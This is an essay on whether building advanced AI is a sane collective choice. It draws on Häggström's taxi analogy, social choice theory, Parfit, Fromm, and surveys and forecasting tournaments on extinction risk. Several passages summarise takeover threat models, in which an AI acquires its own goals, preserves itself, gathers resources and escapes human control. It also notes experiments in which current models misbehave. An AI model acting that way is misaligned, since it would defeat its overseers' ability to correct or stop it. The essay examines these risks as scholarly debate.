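# Is building advanced AI a sane choice for humanity?

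## What does it mean to ask whether building advanced AI is sane?

Several companies, most of the leading ones American, are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches and then exceeds people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Supporters expect it to cure diseases, speed up science and take over drudgery. Many of the people building it, including heads of companies, have also said that it could kill everyone. Whether it is sane for humanity to let this work go ahead is a question partly about odds and partly about ethics and politics. People were arguing over an early version of that question in the 1950s.

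The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, approaches this question by imagining a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. You might say yes in a film, but you decline because "this is real life and you are not insane". If each passenger has forty years left, a 1% chance of death means an average loss of nearly five months of life each, about 40,000 times what the jump would save.

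Häggström compares the taxi case to the decision Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 about whether to release the model GPT-5. In both cases the purpose is harmless, but the possible loss is far larger than the intended gain. Häggström also lists three differences. The first is that the passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for AI. The second is that the stakes in AI are far larger on both sides, since the gain is a product useful to many millions of people and the possible loss is eight billion lives. The third is that the taxi driver asks the passengers for permission, while Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk.

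Häggström thinks all three points call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The point about permission clearly does. Unknown odds are less decisive, since they could turn out far below 1% as well as far above it. The potential gain and loss are both larger with AI, which also leaves the ratio between them open. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, a sensible family might tell the driver to jump at exactly the same odds. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether humanity's situation is more like this family's or the original one's. The taxi also has only one driver, whereas several developers are building advanced AI. Each is putting everyone at risk, and each can say that another will go ahead anyway.

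### What the companies are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) excludes fields that leave no room to exceed human performance, such as noughts and crosses. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) finds "human-level" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. His stricter definition requires AGI to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of top humans.

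Within ten days in November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google completed its Gemini 4 line, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The journalist Madison Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have far more powerful unreleased models, which many of their staff doubt they can safely release. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Even these models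 do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so nobody has built superintelligence. Whether anyone has built AGI depends on whose definition one uses.

How long that remains true depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on benchmarks, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Humans still direct the work, and AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Very few people can make such contributions either, so this limit is stronger evidence against superintelligence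 than against AGI in the looser sense.

The 80% figure deserves some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must take the estimate largely on trust. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because one doubling of speed does not guarantee the next. But even a weaker feedback loop has the effect Luisa Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

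The checking is for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. Alignment is hard partly because engineers make these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system scores well, rather than by writing instructions for each task. As Aguirre explains, nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do to reach a goal.

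Häggström bases the case for danger on three claims: a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, such a machine may arrive soon, and it may acquire goals of its own and put them above human welfare unless its makers succeed in aligning it. The last claim is supported partly by theory and partly by experiments in which existing models misbehave despite their developers' efforts. The theory holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Rejecting any one of the three claims is enough to reject this route to catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out every other route. For example, Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it served a doomsday cult.

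An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. This is broader than the taxi crash because it includes futures in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never again decide what happens to them.

### Rational, wise and sane

A choice is rational if it serves the chooser's aims given the evidence. This standard is weak because it doesn't judge the aims. A taxi driver who minded a five-minute delay more than death, and who had worked out the odds correctly, could rationally jump the bridge to avoid the delay. A wise choice also needs sound aims and a sound sense of how much the chooser doesn't know, and a choice is sane if it has a minimum of both.

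Sanity is a deliberately low bar. Someone who puts their savings into a restaurant, knowing that many restaurants fail, may be unwise, but nobody would call them insane. Calling the building of advanced AI insane means claiming that no reasonable reading of the evidence, combined with any reasonable set of aims, could support it. That is much harder to show than that the builders are mistaken. But showing that building it is sane would establish little, because many sane decisions are bad.

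The outcome of a decision also doesn't settle whether it was sane. Agreeing to let a taxi jump a gap is mad even if the taxi lands safely on the far side ninety-nine times in a hundred. Civilisation carried on after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but that by itself is weak evidence about whether the company had good enough grounds for the release at the time. Likewise, a disaster by itself would be weak evidence that the decision leading to it was careless or poorly founded.

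### Five tests

The minimum standard for sanity is easy to recognise in a taxi passenger, but it needs spelling out for billions of people, most of whom have no part in the decision. Collective sanity means passing the following five tests, at least roughly.

1. Do the means serve the ends? The driver passes, since a successful jump really would save five minutes. With AI the answer is less obvious. Aguirre argues that "tool AI", powerful systems that lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, could deliver most of what people want from AGI. If so, AGI is a poor means even to its supporters' own ends.
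2. Is the risk in proportion to the gain? Here the heart attack changes the answer. The test needs some estimate of both sides, and also a decision about whose gains and losses to count.
3. Have those who bear the risk accepted it? The driver asked, and took no for an answer. Altman, Häggström observes, has asked very few or none of the eight billion others.
4. Can the process respond to evidence, including by stopping? A taxi can brake until it reaches the edge.
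5. Are the people and methods behind the judgement fit to make it? An irritated driver running late is a bad judge of gaps. AI developers know more about their systems than anyone else does, and they also stand to gain most from a favourable verdict.

Anthropic's own rules are a small example of the fourth test. The company set a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly a doubling of its earlier pace, and promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time it gets there. In a stock-market filing in November 2026, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's findings, concluded that it already had. The two assessments may differ by only a few weeks, but when progress is speeding up, a threshold helps only if the people monitoring it notice when they cross it.

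The tests of means and proportion come from the idea of rationality, and those of responsiveness and fitness to judge come from the idea that wisdom requires awareness of one's own ignorance. Consent is a test because a disaster would also kill people who had no part in the decision. A strict utilitarian might count consent as one gain or loss among others, but then a developer who expected a large enough benefit could grant permission on everyone's behalf. The tests address whether the ends are good only indirectly, through who accepts the risk and who does the judging, because humanity has no agreed way to examine the ends directly.

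### Seventy years of the worry

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980. The Free Press recalls that the series was called "The Fabulous Future" and had a generally sunny tone. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of the computer who had also contributed to nuclear weapons, was less optimistic. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that the world had become "both undersized and underorganized". Industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and organising themselves into larger units, but the effects of technology now reached the whole earth, and there was nowhere left to spread.

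In the later part of the essay, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints, von Neumann rejects the obvious remedy of banning dangerous inventions. He argues that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them for long, and that attempts to keep military science secret last perhaps five years. A ban would have to cover the world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it would be a sign that nations had already solved their deeper problems. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept such restraint before the disasters it feared had happened. He saw no alternative to a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require, in the essay's last words, "patience, flexibility, intelligence" (preserved in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*).

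His specific forecasts were less accurate. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and expected deliberate control of the climate on a similar timescale, though he warned that most first guesses about such changes are wrong. He describes computers in the essay as tools for running factories and planning economies, and doesn't suggest that they might one day pursue goals of their own.

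The computing pioneer Alan Turing warned in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that machines would probably take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen: a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Häggström says the idea stayed highly idealised for decades and only recently gained much empirical support. Around 2008 Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out why such a machine might be dangerous by default, and Nick Bostrom developed the case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The people building AI knew the argument early. *ASI existential risk* quotes Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat there is, in an essay he wrote a few months before he co-founded OpenAI.

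Nielsen brought the two lines of thought together in 2024. Von Neumann's problem comes from technology in general, and humanity has coped with it surprisingly well so far. Without the prospect of superintelligence, Nielsen would probably leave it to later generations. But superintelligence could speed up the discovery of every other dangerous technology, and could itself become a threat.

In March 2025 Aguirre proposed prohibiting one kind of technology, an approach von Neumann had ruled out. Aguirre thinks a prohibition can work this time because the most dangerous systems need vast numbers of specialised chips and only a handful of companies make them, so governments could count and cap them. He also cites limits that societies have already placed on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Von Neumann's objection about a world authority still applies, but it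 has less force if a few governments control the supply of chips.

Current answers fall into three broad groups. The first is to build, because the gains could justify the danger. AI Directory's *Nick Bostrom* reports that Bostrom, once known mainly for his warnings, now argues that a small risk of extinction might be worth taking to escape ageing and death. The second is not to build yet, because nobody knows how to keep such a system aligned or under control. Its supporters range from Aguirre, who wants the "gates" closed, to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises the book's argument. The third is that the question rests on false premises, because superintelligence is far off or impossible, or would have much less power over the world than the other two groups assume.

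According to Nielsen, people in the third group complain that the supposed risks sound like low-quality science fiction. The mathematics AI produced in 2026 counts against the view that machines can't do original intellectual work. It counts much less against another objection Nielsen discusses, that science often has to wait for observations, some of which are slow to make, and that an army of super-Einsteins would have to wait too.

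## Can humanity as a whole be rational or irrational?

Nobody decided that humanity should build advanced AI. Sam Altman decided to release GPT-5, researchers picked projects, investors picked companies, and governments mostly let them proceed. The current situation is the combined result of those choices. One might therefore object that the word "insane" applies to no one here, because only someone who thinks and chooses can be insane, and humanity does neither.

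The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took a general version of this position in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They treat the individual as the only real decision-maker, so they discuss rational behaviour only in terms of how well individuals achieve their own goals. Philosophers are often less strict. Holly Lawford-Smith observes that writers on poverty and military intervention regularly assign duties to humanity, or to "the affluent", although these groups lack features of true collectives. If a duty needs someone to carry it out, then a duty assigned to humanity not to build AI might belong to nobody.

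The objection would succeed if groups could never be agents and if only agents could go wrong. Both assumptions are doubtful.

### When a group is an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents, over and above their members. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they hold that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to intervene when the two don't match. These criteria don't require consciousness. Anthropic easily meets them because it has assessments of what its models can do, goals for them, and staff who release a model or hold it back accordingly.

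People hold different beliefs and aims, many of them contradictory, and humanity as a whole mostly lacks a way to combine them and act on the result.

Combining individual judgments is hard, even for three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must decide whether to build an advanced AI system. They agree to build it if and only if it can be made safe and the gains are large enough.

| | It can be made safe | The gains are large enough | So build it |
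|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group's views can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. For example, a majority might think an advanced AI system can be made safe, and a majority might think the gains are large enough to justify building a safe one, yet a majority might still reject the conclusion that it should be built. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

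Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* compares two ways out for the group. If it votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows, it builds the system against the wishes of two of its three members. If it votes only on the conclusion, it doesn't build, but it can't give a reason that most of its members accept. List and Pettit think a group that wants to reason consistently must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject, which is a large part of why they treat the group as an agent in its own right.

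Sceptics reply that the group's view still comes entirely from its members, who can misstate their beliefs. If the premises decide the matter, Ben can block the system by declaring that it can't be made safe, although he thinks it can. The group would then officially hold that the system can't be made safe, which only Carla believes. Anyone who took this for the group's sincere belief would be mistaken.

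A group is collectively rational when its joint judgements and actions fit together and serve its members' aims. In the discursive dilemma, people who each hold consistent views produce inconsistent group judgements by majority vote. This is a good reason to think that rational members don't guarantee a rational group, but a much weaker reason to call humanity irrational. If the members were strangers answering a pollster, their combined answers would be only a curious statistic. The inconsistency becomes a fault only when some body has to act on the answers, and no such body exists for humanity and AI.

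### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose we try to avoid the trouble by ignoring reasons and asking the three only what they want. They rank three options: building at full speed, a slowdown (continuing at a reduced pace) and a ban (prohibiting the work until certain conditions are met).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Build | Slow down | Ban |
| Ben | Slow down | Ban | Build |
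| Carla | Ban | Build | Slow down |

Carla's ranking makes sense given her beliefs, though it looks odd. She thinks the system can't be made safe, so in her view a slowdown would postpone the gains without reducing the danger.

Ana and Carla prefer building to slowing down. Ana and Ben prefer slowing down to a ban. Ben and Carla prefer a ban to building. The majority preferences therefore form a circle, and whoever sets the order of voting can get any result. If the group first votes between building and slowing down, and then puts the winner against a ban, the ban wins. If it first votes between slowing down and a ban, and then puts the winner against building, building wins.

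The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, with three or more options no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
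- It always produces a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method is guaranteed to meet the conditions for every possible set of rankings, but he did not show how often real groups run into trouble. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as some political theorists do following William Riker, that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. If Carla came to believe that extra time would make the system a little safer, she might rank slowing down above building, and slowing down would then beat both of the other options. More generally, majority voting by an odd number of people never produces a cycle if everyone arranges the options along the same line,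 here from fastest to slowest, and likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Some evidence suggests that discussion can move people towards arranging the options along the same line, even when they still disagree about which option is best.

Arrow also considered only methods that use rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of feeling to another's. Under such methods, someone who would mildly like better software sooner counts as much as someone who expects AI to kill their children. If people can give scores instead of rankings, there are more ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

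In 1954, Buchanan made a more basic complaint, asking why a group should have a consistent ranking at all. We expect consistency of a person, and Arrow had simply transferred that expectation to society. Arrow later answered that consistency keeps the result from depending on the path taken to reach it. I think this answer works, at least where the stakes are high. People can object to the order of the votes settling whether to build superintelligence without believing in a group mind.

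### How everyone can do what is best for themselves and lose

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit offers a way to criticise a group's actions without treating the group as an agent. He calls a theory about how to act "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be worse achieved than if nobody had followed it.

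The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of individually rational choices that leave everyone involved worse off. The police question two suspects separately. If both confess, each gets ten years, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twelve. Confessing saves a suspect two years whatever the other does. So both confess, and both serve ten years when they could have served two.

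Larger versions of this problem are common. When fishermen share an overfished lake, each catches more by not holding back, but when they all do this, they eventually can't feed their children. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, or about half an hour in total.

Parfit argues that no fisherman is irrational by the standard of self-interest, since each does better by fishing more, whatever the others do. The failure appears only when we ask how they should all act. If the fishermen were choosing a rule for everyone, it would be in each one's interest to vote for a limit.

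The fishermen's loss results entirely from their own choices, they can see it coming, and every one of them would prefer the alternative. Buchanan and Tullock could reply that the loss is merely unfortunate, like a hurricane, which also leaves everyone worse off and which nobody calls irrational, but a hurricane isn't the result of its victims' choices. A critic also doesn't have to supply any aims for the fishermen, because the criticism is that they are defeating their own.

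The harm from AI is uncertain, but Parfit's argument allows for that. In what he calls a Risky Dilemma, each person gains an expected benefit and together they impose an expected harm on everyone. The small number of AI companies is a bigger problem for applying his argument. Parfit doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side could often see what the other was doing and respond over many rounds. He made the same point about small groups of nations or corporations. A few AI companies watching one another's releases are more like the superpowers than like many fishermen sharing a lake. If one company's restraint could lead others to hold back, restraint might be in its own interest, and the company has less excuse for saying it is trapped.

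The companies' other excuse is that someone else will build advanced AI anyway. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without their shot. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, and argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. His argument works against a developer whose only defence is that its absence would change nothing, but not against one that expects to make the outcome safer by taking part, since that developer claims to make a difference.

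Good intentions may not be enough either. Parfit argued that a theory that gives everyone the same aims, such as making the outcome best for all, can't be directly self-defeating in this way. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that morality sometimes is self-defeating in this way. Even on Parfit's view, people who share an aim can get stuck in a pattern that none of them can improve by changing alone, although they could all do better by changing together.

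### Can a whole society be mad?

In *The Sane Society*, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (1955) argued that a whole society can lack sanity while its members seem normal. As part of his evidence, he cited a count of about eight thousand peace treaties between 1500 BC and 1860, each supposed to be permanent, which lasted about two years on average. Fromm thought nobody would hesitate to call a person insane if they behaved like this and insisted that nothing was wrong.

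Fromm argued that nobody notices a defect when most people share it, and he called this a "socially patterned defect". A person with an unusual defect stands out and suffers for it, but people with a common one feel secure in being like everyone else, and their culture may even treat it as a virtue. Fromm's example is the constant guilt and doubt that Calvin's teachings aroused, which believers regarded as especially valuable. He called shared madness a *folie à millions*, after the *folie à deux* in which two people share a delusion.

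Fromm quotes a passage in which Sigmund Freud had already identified the difficulty with such diagnoses. A doctor recognises a neurotic patient by the contrast with surroundings that the doctor assumes are normal. If the whole society is ill, there is no such contrast, and the doctor needs another standard. Fromm based his on a theory of human nature. Mullahy (1955), reviewing the book, pointed out that this requires psychic qualities common to all humans, governed by universal laws that we can discover. In *The Psychology of Normalcy*, published in Dissent, Fromm acknowledged that most social scientists of the time rejected his starting assumption.

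Critics can fairly say that Fromm built his own values into his theory. For example, he counted the pursuit of power and fame as pathological, which looks more like a moral judgement than a medical one. His statistics don't settle the matter. He added the suicide and homicide rates for 1946 and got 35.76 per 100,000 adults for Denmark and 10.39 for Spain. He took such figures as a warning about prosperous democracies, but admitted that they proved nothing by themselves. Spain was then a dictatorship, and few people would call it the saner society.

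Either side of the argument about AI could use the same method, but each would be assuming an answer to the question in dispute. An opponent could diagnose a socially patterned defect in engineers who calmly discuss the chance that their work will kill everyone, and a supporter could diagnose one in a civilisation that has grown used to everybody dying of old age.

Fromm said that a belief does not become true because millions of people share it, and this part of his argument doesn't depend on his theory of human nature. Building something that might cause human extinction can come to feel ordinary in a company where everyone does it, but that feeling is not evidence that the risk is acceptable.

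### What humanity would need in order to decide

In Parfit's sense of collective irrationality, the only defensible one, people are irrational when their actions together defeat aims they already have and another pattern of action open to them would serve those aims better. Whether this is true of building AI depends on how large the risk is and whether there are real alternatives. If the developers are right that everyone can expect to gain, building AI does not defeat those aims. But the charge is coherent, and it does not require humanity to have a group mind. The five tests of collective sanity do not require one either, because they can be applied to a decision-making process even when no single agent is in charge of it.

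Humanity might still become something more like an agent. The philosopher Toby Ord compares it to an adolescent gaining power while still immature. Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, considers the objection that history follows general laws whatever individuals intend, much as a gas has a predictable pressure however its molecules move. If so, it would make no sense to praise or blame humanity for where it ends up. Sandberg replies that small groups sometimes change the course of history. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference, for instance, created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and a different meeting might have produced something else.

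Sandberg nevertheless thinks humanity currently has little autonomy, because its institutions can reflect on what it is doing but have too little control over what states do. He expects autonomy to be a matter of degree. A person with conflicting impulses can still be autonomous, so humanity might not need a world government to be autonomous. It would need ways to reason together about its goals and act reliably on its conclusions. Sandberg suggests that AI could help provide these, which is a problem if humanity needs them before it can decide whether to build the AI.

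The Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of Sandberg's examples of successful coordination, comes close to meeting List and Pettit's criteria on a single problem. Scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer, governments agreed they wanted it to stop, and the treaty restricted the chemicals responsible. Advanced AI lacks even shared measurements, as the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic show.

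## How well can anyone judge the size of the risk?

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, because there haven't been any. The available estimates are mostly the judgments of AI researchers and skilled forecasters. They range from roughly zero to near certainty, and months of argument have hardly narrowed the range.

### What AI researchers estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more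 likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

A different random group answered a narrower question, about extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The two answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Perhaps the narrower wording brought a particular story to mind. Respondents to the same survey also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

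So the 5% is a rough estimate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "existential-risk" outlook. Only 15% of those invited replied, which is normal for a large survey of experts, but it means that people worried about AI may be over-represented.

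In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, without asking for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud next year, so this result is consistent with the earlier survey. But it suggests that many researchers will estimate the chance of extinction when asked but would not raise the subject themselves.

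The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average answer to almost the same question was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

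AI systems' estimates of the risk vary much less than people's. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 question. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what humans have written, including the surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence about the risk.

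### What forecasters estimate

AI researchers have no special skill at prediction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 therefore paired experts with "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The 169 participants spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change one another's minds, with money for those who succeeded. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

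The sample of experts was skewed. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers pointed this out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and noted that half the experts had dropped out.

A good record on short-range forecasts seems to be little help in judging who is right about extinction. Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and they show that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did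 forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

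| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The event in question is not extinction, and it covers only part of existential risk, because a permanent loss of control might not kill anyone.

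Much then depends on which row applies, and forecasters have a poor record here. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). AI has already helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. As late as spring 2026, the panel's median date for AGI, on a demanding definition, was 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). By the panel's own figures, experts who have since come to expect rapid progress should raise their estimate of the danger about fivefold.

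Some higher estimates are for much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

In spring 2023 the same institute tried to find out why argument changes so few minds. It brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding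 doesn't explain the gap.

Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving around 90% odds that by 2100 it would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, the worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. A good part of the apparent gap between the groups, a factor of more than a hundred, therefore comes from disagreement about timing.

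The groups also started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Even so, one sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

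In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises in what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, and to sort them into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. About 40% of the root disagreements were over causal claims, 26% over forecasts, 19% over facts and 11% over values, although facts made up 39% of the premises.

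One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI capability to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, with each person's AI assistant screening out hostile systems much as a spam filter screens out junk mail. He points out that every past breakthrough has led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy answers that humanity would get no second try after an existential failure. He compares permanently controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

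Both arguments are weaker than they sound. LeCun's historical cases all come from disasters that people survived and could respond to. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee of safety, which nobody has for nuclear weapons either, and the risk this century could be low even if nobody can guarantee safety forever.

Few of the disagreements were about values, but that may be because these guests mostly discussed what AI will do. Two people who both find extinction unacceptable may still differ widely over how much risk of it they would accept in return for a cure for ageing.

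### Those who reject the premises

Some critics object to even asking for a probability. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted by Project Syndicate, calls the focus on catastrophe from AGI excessive. He argues that it treats AI as a kind of person and distracts from who controls it and for what purpose.

A fuller attack appeared in Persuasion in July 2026, in reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence. The writer, a veteran of the computer industry, thinks the case for doom rests on three false assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a measurable quantity on which machines could overtake us. The writer compares it to beauty or virtue, and says a program can pass a bar exam without being fit to practise law. The second is that machines could improve themselves without limit. The writer replies that programs have rewritten programs for decades and that nearly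 every real process eventually levels off. The third is that machines would develop goals of their own and decide to get rid of us, which the writer finds preposterous. The writer also says the argument becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity", since an AI that can design a virus could also design the vaccine.

People who worry about AI can accept much of this. Their argument requires machines that are better than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and engineering, but it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Self-improvement may well level off, but it doesn't have to do so near the human level. Machines wouldn't have to hate us either, since humans exterminated large mammals for reasons other than dislike. The vaccine is also less reassuring than it looks, because a virus spreads by itself, while people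 have to make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people.

The writer in Persuasion also says that anyone can now read a chatbot's reasoning. But when Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know a system's true reasons for a choice.

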